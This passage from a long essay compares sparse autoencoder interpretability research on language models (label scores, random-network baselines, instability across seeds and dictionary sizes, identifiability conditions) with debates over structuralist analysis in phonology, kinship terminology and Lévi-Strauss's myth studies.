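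Real layers also contain steps such as the ReLU, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. The networks sometimes made the data look even sparser. The researchers left open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure already in language or add more.

The label "the word *dog*" may be true of a latent in a random network, but it doesn't show what a model learned in training. Riffaterre made a similar distinction when he accepted the grammatical patterns in "Les Chats" but denied that all of them affected readers.

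Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks that the label scores had not shown. They measured how each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it falls equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. Latents in the random models mostly activated on one or a few tokens, even in late layers. The researchers treated entropy as only a rough sign of abstractness.

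The paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a later paper on random baselines, still cites it under that title. The current title is about the scores, and the conclusion is similarly limited, as Heap and colleagues say they haven't shown that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many of its concepts are rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be.

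Culler's use of Jakobson's prose was a similar control. He applied the method to material that should have lacked the organization it was supposed to reveal, and still found symmetries. But he had no score for comparing the prose with the poems. Heap and colleagues could compare all five versions on the same scale, and the noise control showed that automatic interpretation doesn't produce good scores for just any material.

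### Latents with more than one meaning

A label can also score well while missing one of a latent's meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a latent that activates on both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only about 0.01% of tokens. If researchers test the label "Socrates" on 100 random tokens, there is a 99% chance that none of them activates the latent. The judge then answers "no" every time and gets a perfect score. Fuzzing avoids this problem by including examples that activate the latent, but it still tests only whether a token activates the latent, not how strongly.

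Zhang and Wang therefore designed a harder test. They sort excerpts into three groups by how strongly each excerpt activates the latent (weakly, moderately or strongly). The judge sees one excerpt from each group and has to rank all three using only the label. An answer counts only if the whole order is right, so random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

The test was checked on 80 artificial latents. Each had a correct label and a wrong one that swapped what activated the latent strongly with what activated it moderately. The new test scored the correct label higher for all 80. An older method that sorts activations into fixed intervals did so for 67, and yes-or-no methods such as fuzzing did so for at most 22.

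Zhang and Wang then applied the test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. They also measured each latent's *dominance*, its average share of the total activation in the SAE's code. For example, if three latents have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the first has a 60% share. They divided the latents of each SAE into quarters by dominance. The table gives the percentage of correct rankings for five of the seven designs they tested:

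| SAE design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| ReLU with a penalty | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 58.0 |

All these results are far above chance, so the labels contain information. Averaged over all the SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the SAEs.

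A low score might only mean that the explainer wrote a poor label. Zhang and Wang tried longer labels and different explainers and judges, but the average gap remained. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where they could check the latents without a language model. Again, the dominant latents were less likely to respond to only one concept.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the latents contributing most to the model's computation are the hardest to interpret. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because dominance measures a latent's share of the SAE's code, not its effect on the model's output. But it does show that the latents making up most of an SAE's code can be harder to interpret than an average over all its latents suggests.

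The dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate one another. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the directions are the same). In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times the average number of redundant partners.

Label scores test only when a latent activates, not what its direction does to the model's output, so they can't reveal that two latents with different labels have similar effects. In one SAE trained on a small Pythia model, for example, one latent activated on *the* and another on possessives such as *its* and *whose*. They activated 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only seven times together. A label for each would probably be accurate and score well. Yet their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations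 usually made *aim* a more likely next token in a set of test prompts.

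## Many decompositions of the same data

Even if an analyst chooses a suitable form of unit and labels every unit accurately, a different division of the same material may work just as well. Linguists ran into this problem in phonology, where structuralist analysis was strongest.

In a 1934 paper on the "non-uniqueness" of phonemic solutions, the linguist Yuen Ren Chao argued that the sounds of a language can usually be reduced to phonemes in more than one way. Mandarin has a well-known case. The consonants now spelled *j*, *q* and *x* occur only before vowels made with the tongue high and at the front of the mouth. Three other sets of consonants never occur there: *g*, *k*, *h*; *z*, *c*, *s*; and *zh*, *ch*, *sh*. Swapping *j* for *g*, *z* or *zh* therefore never turns one Mandarin word into another. A linguist can treat *j* as the form that one of *g*, *z* or *zh* takes before those vowels,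 or as a separate phoneme. Chao thought that such solutions were good or bad for particular purposes rather than simply right or wrong.

In a 1952 textbook review, Fred Householder named two attitudes linguists could take to the fact that the same data can be decomposed in many ways. On the "God's truth" view, a language has a structure and the linguist's job is to find it. On the "hocus-pocus" view, a language is a mass of data, and the linguist imposes a structure by arranging it. Researchers who make the strong claim about latents hold the God's truth view of neural networks, while the weak claim is compatible with either view.

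The anthropologist Robbins Burling borrowed Householder's terms for the subtitle of *Cognition and Componential Analysis* (1964). Others had noticed that a set of kin terms could sometimes have two analyses. Burling asked how many were logically possible, and what that number meant for the claim that an analysis describes how people think. Componential analysis requires only that any two terms differ in at least one component, and a great many sets of components meet that requirement.

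### Three analyses of four words

The smallest interesting case has four terms. Suppose a language has separate words for a man's brother, a man's sister, a woman's brother and a woman's sister. There are three ways to divide four words into two pairs, and here all three make sense:

| | Speaker is male | Sibling is male | Both are the same sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's brother | + | + | + |
| Man's sister | + | − | − |
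| Woman's brother | − | + | − |
| Woman's sister | − | − | + |

Any two of the three columns are enough to tell the four words apart, but one is not. This gives three possible analyses, each using two columns. If + is 1 and − is −1, each column is the product of the other two, so an analyst can translate any of these analyses into another without losing information. Mathematicians call this a change of basis. A surveyor makes a similar change by recording positions as distances north-east and north-west instead of north and east.

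Lévi-Strauss's checks of economy and reconstruction don't distinguish the three decompositions, because all three do equally well on both. The words a language uses sometimes give a clue. English *brother* and *sister* depend on the sibling's sex. Ward Goodenough's encyclopedia entry *Componential Analysis* reports that on the Fijian island of Moala, a man calls his brother *taciqu* and a woman uses the same word for her sister. That word depends on whether the two siblings are the same sex. A language with a separate word for each of the four relationships would give no such clue.

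The number of alternatives grows quickly with the number of words. Eight words can go on the corners of a cube in 8! = 40,320 ways. This counts each analysis 48 times, because swapping the two values of a feature or reordering the features doesn't change the analysis. So there are 840 ways to distinguish eight words with three two-valued features. For sixteen words and four features, there are about 54 billion.

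Conklin's analysis of the eight Hanunóo pronouns is therefore one of 840. Most of the others use questions that nobody could state without listing the pronouns, which is a good reason to reject them. But some use only questions that are easy to state. Instead of asking whether a pronoun includes the speaker, an analyst could ask whether it includes exactly one of the speaker and the hearer. Together with Conklin's other two questions, this still separates all eight pronouns.

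Dell Hymes and Charles Frake replied in defence of componential analysis. They argued that an ethnographer can question speakers to find out which distinctions matter to them, and so doesn't have to choose among the possibilities by logic alone. Burling answered that such methods had been demonstrated only on small examples, such as the difference between coins and bills. He asked for a full analysis of some vocabulary other than kin terms or pronouns, and suggested American names for trees. He wrote that analyses that allowed no alternatives would prove him wrong. Other anthropologists later tested two rival analyses of English kin terms on speakers.

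Goodenough, one of the inventors of the method, reported that rival analyses of a kinship vocabulary usually agreed on the broadest distinctions and differed on the narrower ones. In Moala, the broadest distinction was the number of generations between two relatives, which was the only distinction that applied to every term. The data can therefore determine some parts of an analysis well and leave other parts arbitrary.

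### The fortune-teller's cards

Lévi-Strauss was more optimistic about finding the one right answer. In *The Structural Study of Myth*, he imagined an observer who knows nothing about playing cards and records a fortune-teller's sessions over a long time. The observer also knows something about each client, such as their age and circumstances. Lévi-Strauss claimed that with enough recordings and mathematical ability, the observer could reconstruct the deck, including the number of cards and the four suits. He thought someone studying myths was in a similar position.

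This could work under certain conditions:

- There is a deck, and it stays the same from one session to the next.
- What the fortune-teller says depends on the cards according to fixed rules.
- Each session uses only a few cards, so that the observer can separate their effects.
- The cards turn up in varied combinations. If two of them always came together, the observer would take them for one card.
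- The observer hears enough sessions for all of this to show.

Even then, the observer might not discover the suits. If the fortune-teller gave each of the 52 cards a meaning that had nothing to do with its suit, a stack of 52 numbered tickets would produce the same recordings. If the suits did matter, they would pose the same problem as the four siblings. Hearts pair with diamonds by colour, with spades because both are major suits in bridge, and with clubs because both symbols are rounded. Any two of these contrasts are enough to distinguish all four suits.

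The comparison assumes that a deck exists, but whether myths have one was the point in dispute. Dictionary learning depends on nearly the same conditions, except that directions replace the cards and addition is the fixed rule for combining them. But AI researchers can repeat the whole reconstruction with one setting changed and check whether they get the same directions.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

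Leask and colleagues varied the number of latents, training eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents each. They also studied two SAEs trained on a Gemma model. To see what a larger SAE had learned, they inserted its latents into a smaller one, which they called stitching. A latent that helped the smaller SAE rebuild activations more accurately carried information that SAE had lacked, while one that made it less accurate duplicated something it already represented.

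The SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase *make sure*. The SAE with 768 had no similar latent, and its closest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text that activated the *make sure* latent than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

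Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. This suggests that a larger SAE both splits broad latents into narrower ones and merges broad latents with each other, as in Smith's example of a latent for each combination of colour and shape.

Leask and colleagues then trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It represented each of 49,152 directions as a mixture of about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein was split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital *E*. The one for rugby included sports, Ireland and words that start with *R*. To test these mixtures, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the parts and had it choose which of five original latents they came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random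 guessing.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether latents are atomic than about whether dictionaries are complete. The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. More importantly, anyone can write a direction as a sum of other directions, so such a sum doesn't show that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining those parts. Similarly, an English speaker can define *uncle* by sex, generation and so on, and may still think of an uncle as one thing.

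The choice of dictionary size remains a problem for the strong claim. Leask and colleagues found no size at which the dictionary stabilized, and they called the choice subjective. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they were unsure whether a canonical set of units exists.

### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, changing only the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting point. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same text in the same order.

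An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to match each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the encoder patterns and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same match both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

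With nine SAEs to compare, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no partner in any of the others. Many of these had low label scores, but some had very good ones. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The latent matched to it in the second SAE responded to fragments of longer words, and the two directions had almost nothing in common. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would not have known that the first latent existed.

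Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses. They attribute the differences to local optima. Training improves an SAE in small steps until no small step helps, and where it stops depends on where it started. One dictionary could therefore be better than all the rest without training finding it, whereas in the problem of the four siblings the three analyses tie exactly.

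### Latents that come back

An overall percentage doesn't show whether the same latents recur across runs or each run finds different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues could check this with their 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar direction, again with a cutoff of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two groups used different models, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder patterns to match.

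Individual latents varied widely around the average. Gerasimov and colleagues classed about 52% of them as stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% as unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

Stable latents were also active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. The labels of unstable latents mostly described surface details such as capital letters and punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word *substring*, compared with 11% for stable latents. The labels of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and grammatical constructions. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

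Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the SAE's code and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because the unstable ones are less active. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. This supports the God's truth view, since the latents that matter most to the model's output are also the ones that appear in most runs.

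The unstable latents turned out not to be random either. Two SAEs can divide the same region of activation space in different ways, as a small example shows. Suppose that part of an activation lies in a plane, and that one SAE covers the plane with the three triangular directions used earlier:

**d**₁ = (1, 0)  **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)  **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A second SAE learns the opposite of each direction: (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). Each trio can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two positive weights. For instance, (1, 0) is the first SAE's **d**₁ and the sum of the second SAE's last two directions. But the closest match between a direction in one trio and a direction in the other is 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. A researcher using the 0.7 cutoff would report that the SAEs had no latents in common, although they cover the same plane.

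Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the regions they covered closely matched across runs. The researchers also tested the idea on artificial 32-dimensional data, made from 80 features that pointed in all directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers note that this shows how instability could arise but doesn't prove that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

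More training helped only up to a point. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE made a larger difference:

| Design | Average active latents | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
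| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design is also the least accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by collecting latents from many runs, removing duplicates and building a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After a little more training, the new SAE was nearly as accurate as an ordinary TopK SAE and much more stable. This method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

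### More data and crowded neighbourhoods

Too little training data could also explain why SAEs disagree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and used Paulo and Belrose's test for shared latents. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B:

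| Tokens | BatchTopK: same partner both times | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner both times | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference did. One dictionary can therefore be almost as accurate as another while sharing only 2% of its latents, which clearly shows that the decomposition is not unique.

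Having the same partner doesn't mean much, even though the partner columns look more encouraging. One latent from a 5-million-token SAE responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. When the directions were very similar, the meanings matched too. For example, both latents in one such pair responded to comparatives, such as those followed by *than*.

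Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a way to identify stable latents that takes less compute than training many SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds and measured six properties of each latent within a single SAE. One was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

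Crowded latents were more stable than others. The researchers had expected them to be less stable, because a crowded region would seem to leave more freedom to place directions differently. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency. All six properties together reached 0.87. A predictor fitted to Pythia 70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models as predictors fitted to those models.

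Lim and colleagues tested whether crowded latents seem to recur only because the other SAE is likely to have some direction nearby. They did this by comparing when the latents were active. Stable latents and their best matches were active on nearly the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the correlation for the second-best match was at most 0.03. The matches for stable latents therefore seem genuine, but we can't learn much from this check about unstable latents, which by definition had no match.

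In this study, the share of stable latents fell from about 64% with 64 latents active at a time to about 56% with 128 and only 3.4% with 256. Most of the latents in the last SAE were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. The model and the text were the same throughout, so how much structure a researcher finds depends heavily on the number of active latents.

### When is the answer unique?

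Mathematicians have studied when dictionary learning has a single answer. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted this work to SAEs. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same directions and nearly the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. This definition requires only that the runs agree, not that they find the model's true features. It is a minimum requirement, since runs that disagree can't all be right.

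They first proved that two SAEs can have the same directions and still decompose an input differently. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for instance, two SAEs could build the earlier example, (3, 1), from different pairs. The theorem is that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

Their positive result is that an SAE is nearly identifiable under four conditions:

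| Condition | Is it known to hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| The SAE rebuilds activations accurately | Partly: the main TopK SAEs on GPT-2 explain 89% of the variation |
| The data cover the possible activations densely | Unknown |
| Latents that occur together have clearly different directions | Approximately, in trained dictionaries |
| Latents occur in varied combinations | Not where one feature always implies another |

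The third condition is called the approximate restricted isometry property. For any two activations in the data, take all the latents that either of them uses. Then for every list of weights **z** on those latents, the following has to hold, where *D* is the table of directions and δ is a small number:

(1 − δ)‖**z**‖² ≤ ‖*D***z**‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖**z**‖²

Codes that are far apart have to produce activations that are far apart. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2). One code uses one unit of the first latent, and another uses one unit of the second. The squared distance between the codes is 2, but the squared distance between their activations is only about 0.04, so a little noise could make one activation look like the other. If the directions were at right angles, both squared distances would be 2.

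Researchers can measure this property in any trained SAE, and Nelson and colleagues report that the dictionaries SAEs learn in practice approximately satisfy it. Researchers can't measure it in the model's own features, though, because nobody has a list of them.

The fourth condition is the hardest to accept for language. It requires, among other things, that for each latent, two activations can share that latent and no other. If a model represents dogs with an animal feature and a dog feature, any two texts about dogs share both, so the true features break the condition. An SAE that has absorbed the animal direction into its dog latent can satisfy it, because a text about dogs then needs only one latent. Every run could then produce the same wrong dictionary.

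More data doesn't remove the need for such conditions. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will end up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. They assumed that both SAEs have the same training objective, that the samples come to represent the same distribution, and that training finds the best solution. They also assumed that all the best solutions contain the same latents, which someone who doubts the strong claim would deny.

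Nelson and colleagues also changed the SAE's design to match the theory more closely. One change allows negative weights, because ordinary SAEs often learn a direction and its opposite as two separate latents. In the plane example, the two trios would then count as the same dictionary with the signs reversed. Their two new designs were more stable and more accurate than standard TopK SAEs, so some of the instability that earlier studies found may come from the SAE's design and not from the model.

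### Agreement and shared bias

If two SAEs learn different latents from the same activations, they can't both be complete lists of the model's units. This is strong evidence against reading any single SAE as such a list. Agreement between SAEs is weaker evidence that they have found the model's units. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, always gives the same answer on the same data, but few people would conclude from this that a network computes with principal components.

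SAEs that differ only in their seeds share a training objective, a dictionary size and a level of sparsity, and may agree because of these shared settings. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also each used the same data in the same order for all their runs. Lim and colleagues think this probably made their SAEs easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and suspect that this helped another group match latents between layers. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random numbers.

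But shared bias can't be the whole explanation. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random parameters, the stable latents almost disappeared. The training method was the same, so the stability on the trained GPT-2 must depend at least partly on what the model had learned. A stronger test would be to look for the same latents with a different kind of method, or at least with shuffled data and several SAE designs. Even that wouldn't show whether the model uses them. As Lim and colleagues point out, latents that respond to the same text need not play the same role in the model's computation.

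It is also unclear whether a region that every run finds could count as a unit if the directions within it change from run to run. This seems reasonable for a small region. If a model stores the days of the week in a plane, researchers can measure or edit a position in that plane without deciding which directions in it are basic. Similarly, all three analyses of the sibling terms describe the same pattern of likenesses and differences, and an anthropologist could treat that pattern as the finding.

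The region that the unstable latents cover is much larger. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, it has between 59% and 65% as many dimensions as the whole activation. Two regions of that size would overlap a good deal even if chosen at random, and one could hold thousands of unrelated details about spelling and punctuation. Knowing where the region lies is useful, but much less specific than knowing that a language distinguishes voiced from voiceless consonants. Gerasimov and colleagues leave recovering individual features within the region to future work.

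## Whether the analysis could have failed

When several analyses fit the same material, a researcher needs some result that could rule one of them out. Critics of Lévi-Strauss complained that no result could do this to his. Their complaint covers three separate faults:

- The analyst never says what the theory predicts.
- The analyst meets an exception and adds a transformation that turns it into support.
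- The analyst makes a prediction, it fails, and the theory stays as it was.

The last fault is the opposite of unfalsifiability, since a claim that has failed a test was testable, but the two can look alike to an outsider.

### A clever dialectic

Lévi-Strauss himself had made this complaint about psychoanalysts and other anthropologists. He wrote that if they could explain both evil grandmothers and kind ones, "a clever dialectic will always find a way" to claim a meaning.

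Lévi-Strauss's treatment of Oedipus is open to the same objection. His chart worked whether or not Oedipus blinds himself, an episode he believed the earliest versions lacked. In *The Structural Study of Myth* he also found meaning in the difference between the versions, because the injury moves from the foot to the head as the theme moves towards self-destruction. The analysis fits the versions with the blinding, the versions without it, and the change from one to the other, so it is hard to think of a version that would have contradicted it.

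He considered whether a newly discovered version could change the picture. He agreed that it could if only one or two were known, but thought the worry became merely theoretical once there were enough. He compared this to seeing a room only in mirrors. Four or five reflections from different angles would be enough to show that no large piece of furniture was missing. But mirrors follow a fixed law, and an observer who could decide whether each reflection showed a chair or the opposite of a chair would learn much less about the room.

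Kurzweil (1975) objected that the method of *Mythologiques* "can't be validated". For example, Lévi-Strauss explained a jaguar's closed jaws in one myth by the wide-open jaws in another. If the jaws had been open in both, he could have pointed to the likeness instead.

Reversals can still be good evidence if the rules for them are strict. Suppose an analyst compares two stories on five details, each with two possible values. If a detail counts as a match whether it is the same or reversed, every pair of stories matches. If the analyst has to reverse either all five details or none, only 2 of the 32 possible second stories match the first, or about 6%. A match would then be evidence that the stories are related, as long as the analyst hadn't picked the five details because they fitted. Lévi-Strauss used the looser rule for Cinderella and Ash-Boy. He counted the characters' shared rise into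 a higher class as a sign of a relationship, and he also counted their opposite sexes and looks.

Lévi-Strauss sometimes made a prediction that others could check. In 1966 he contrasted boiled food, which families tend to cook for themselves, with roast food, which they offer to guests. He inferred that cannibals would usually boil people, and that they would roast enemies more often than relatives. He said statistical research on this would be interesting.

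Shankman (1969), in *Le Rôti et le Bouilli*, took up the question by collecting reports of how cannibals cooked. *Unquiet meals make ill digestions* describes the result as a "veritable smorgasbord" of methods. People had boiled and roasted bodies, but also steamed them, smoked them and baked them in earth ovens, so a contrast between boiling and roasting left out much of what they did.

### The Asdiwal dispute

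The longest argument about evidence concerned Asdiwal, the Tsimshian hero. In the best-known version, a famine sends a mother and her daughter walking towards each other along a frozen river. A supernatural stranger marries the daughter, and their son Asdiwal becomes a great hunter. He marries first in the sky and then on earth, hunts in the mountains and at sea, and finally turns to stone on a mountainside. A sequel tells of his son Waux.

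*Structuralism and "The Story of Asdiwal"* (McLaren, 1990) describes the oppositions Lévi-Strauss found in the story's geography, economy, family life and cosmology, such as high and low, land and water, and hunting in the mountains and hunting at sea. He connected them all to a conflict in Tsimshian society. The Tsimshian traced descent through women, but he took it as their norm that a couple lived with the husband's people, so a boy would belong to his mother's family and grow up with his father's.

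Marriage to a mother's brother's daughter was supposed to reconcile the two sides. Waux makes such a marriage, and he and his wife both die. Lévi-Strauss read the myth as an admission that the solution fails. Where the story departed from Tsimshian life, he could say that it showed the reverse of real life.

A version from the Nass River fitted the analysis less well. Lévi-Strauss called it "very poor" and argued that a myth loses detail when it passes to people with a different way of life, but that it may then become inverted and regain some of its precision. He described the Nass version as both "reduced" and "reversed". Almost any version that didn't fit could be explained in one of these two ways.

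His claims about Tsimshian society were easier to test, and two anthropologists did so in 1974. John Adams argued that a Tsimshian could have lived Asdiwal's life, so the story did not invert Tsimshian life. Adams also thought the story was an *adaox*, a history that belonged to one house and justified its rights to names and hunting grounds. McLaren doubts this, because only members of the house could tell such a history, and collectors had recorded the story from at least three people in different places.

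Alice Kasakoff showed that newer research on the Tsimshian differed from, and in places contradicted, the facts Lévi-Strauss had relied on. McLaren considers it unfair to blame Lévi-Strauss for this, since he could not have known. That is a good defence of his scholarship, but his analysis still depended on those facts.

In "Asdiwal crumbles" (1976), Thomas, Kronenfeld and Kronenfeld went back to the sources Lévi-Strauss did have. He had suggested that children moved to their mother's brother's house at a certain age, which would make the conflict between the two families sharper. The ethnographic sources supported this no more than they supported children moving freely between the two houses. Lévi-Strauss had also called it "rash" of Franz Boas, who collected the versions of the myth he used, to infer Tsimshian customs from the myths, but he then used Boas's account as evidence of how the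 Tsimshian really lived.

McLaren shows how circular this was. Boas spent about seven and a half weeks in Tsimshian territory, much of it writing down texts, and based his description of the society on its myths. Lévi-Strauss made 73 references to ethnography, 34 of them to Boas's *Tsimshian Mythology* and only nine to the work of Viola Garfield, who doubted that the Tsimshian preferred the kind of marriage the whole interpretation depended on.

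Thomas and the Kronenfelds objected mainly that the procedure was arbitrary. Lévi-Strauss could have connected the same social conflict with other oppositions, or the same oppositions with another conflict.

McLaren blames Lévi-Strauss rather than structuralism. Lévi-Strauss's own rules required an analyst to compare every version of a myth, but he took the structure of the Asdiwal story from one version and then looked for it in the others. McLaren reanalysed the story using all the versions and found that its theme was rivalry and its basic opposition between competition and cooperation. This may well be a better reading, but two structural analyses of the same myth have now found different basic oppositions, and the method has no agreed way to decide between them.

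The Asdiwal analysis made testable claims about where people lived and whom they married, and several of them held up poorly. Its claim that the myth expresses an unresolved contradiction was much harder to refute, because an analyst could always substitute a different contradiction.

### Order across many versions

Doja (2006), in *The shoulders of our giants*, reports the charge that Lévi-Strauss's hypotheses were self-validating, and replies that Lévi-Strauss judged his method by the relevance of its results. On this view, the evidence is the order that the analysis brings to hundreds of seemingly unrelated stories, and a single chart proves little.

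Doja bases part of the defence on information theory, which influenced Lévi-Strauss. Noise damages a message, but someone with many damaged copies may be able to restore it. For example, if 10% of the yes-or-no items in each copy are wrong at random, taking the majority answer across three copies reduces the error rate to 2.8%. In the same way, a large set of variants could reveal a pattern that no single variant shows clearly.

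This is a fair argument for using many versions. But the vote works only because the receiver counts a wrong item as an error. A receiver who could also treat it as a deliberate reversal could restore almost any message. Lévi-Strauss also had no control, such as a set of unrelated stories, to compare with the order he found. He tested his theory on all the known versions of the Zuni origin myth and wrote that it proved "sound" in every case, but he didn't say what would have made it unsound.

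Doja admits that Lévi-Strauss was sometimes wrong about details but holds that his major generalizations survive. That is reasonable when other evidence supports a generalization, but in the Asdiwal analysis the details about residence and marriage were the evidence. In *The Structuralism of Levi-Strauss*, even de Ruijter, a sympathetic critic, wanted structuralists to state the rules of argument by which they could prove something.

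### A structural claim that took a risk

Sara Nerlove and A. Kimball Romney showed in 1967 that a structural study of kinship could do better. Boster describes how they distinguished eight kinds of sibling by the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex, and which of the two is older. A language can use anything from one word for all eight to a separate word for each.

Nerlove and Romney then counted the possible systems. Three things can be grouped in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one apart from the other two. Eight things can be grouped in 4,140 ways. In a sample of 245 societies, they found just 12 regular types and a handful of exceptions.

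If every society had picked a system at random, the sample should have contained about 238 different systems. This comparison overstates how surprising the actual count is, because societies inherit words from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. But the researchers had listed the possible systems without assuming which ones people would use, so the count could have come out very differently.

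The explanation for the small number of systems, which relied partly on limits on how people form categories, could also have failed. Words that needed an "or" in their definition, such as a single word for a man's elder brother or a woman's younger sister, were rare. No system made the speaker's sex its primary distinction, a claim anyone could test by looking for a language that did.

Only 10% of the societies divided siblings by the sibling's sex alone, as English does, so the researchers had not simply found the English system everywhere. Speakers of Awajún in Peru, for instance, use one word for a man's brother, another for a woman's sister, and a third for any sibling of the opposite sex.

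Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne objected that anthropologists could find universals like these by making the subject narrow enough. Boster replies that the narrow subject probably made a systematic comparison possible. The objection still limits the conclusion, because regularity among sibling words doesn't show that myths are equally regular.

### What would count against dictionary learning

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an SAE of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features is as safe as any claim about myth, because nobody can train such an SAE. Other claims about dictionary learning are easier to test, but a bad result can count against several different things:

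| Possible result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Larger dictionaries still leave out something the model uses | the idea that activations are sums of a few directions, or the way SAEs learn them |
| SAEs miss features that researchers built into artificial data | SAEs as a way to find features |
| Dictionaries with random parts score as well as trained ones | the scores as evidence that latents are features |
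| A simpler method detects concepts just as well | the usefulness of latents for that task |

### The error that remains

An SAE's copy of an activation is never exact. Claflin's SAE, which had 50,000 latents, explained 86.4% of the variation in a model's activations. The unexplained 13.6% would not matter much if it were noise with no effect on the model's output.

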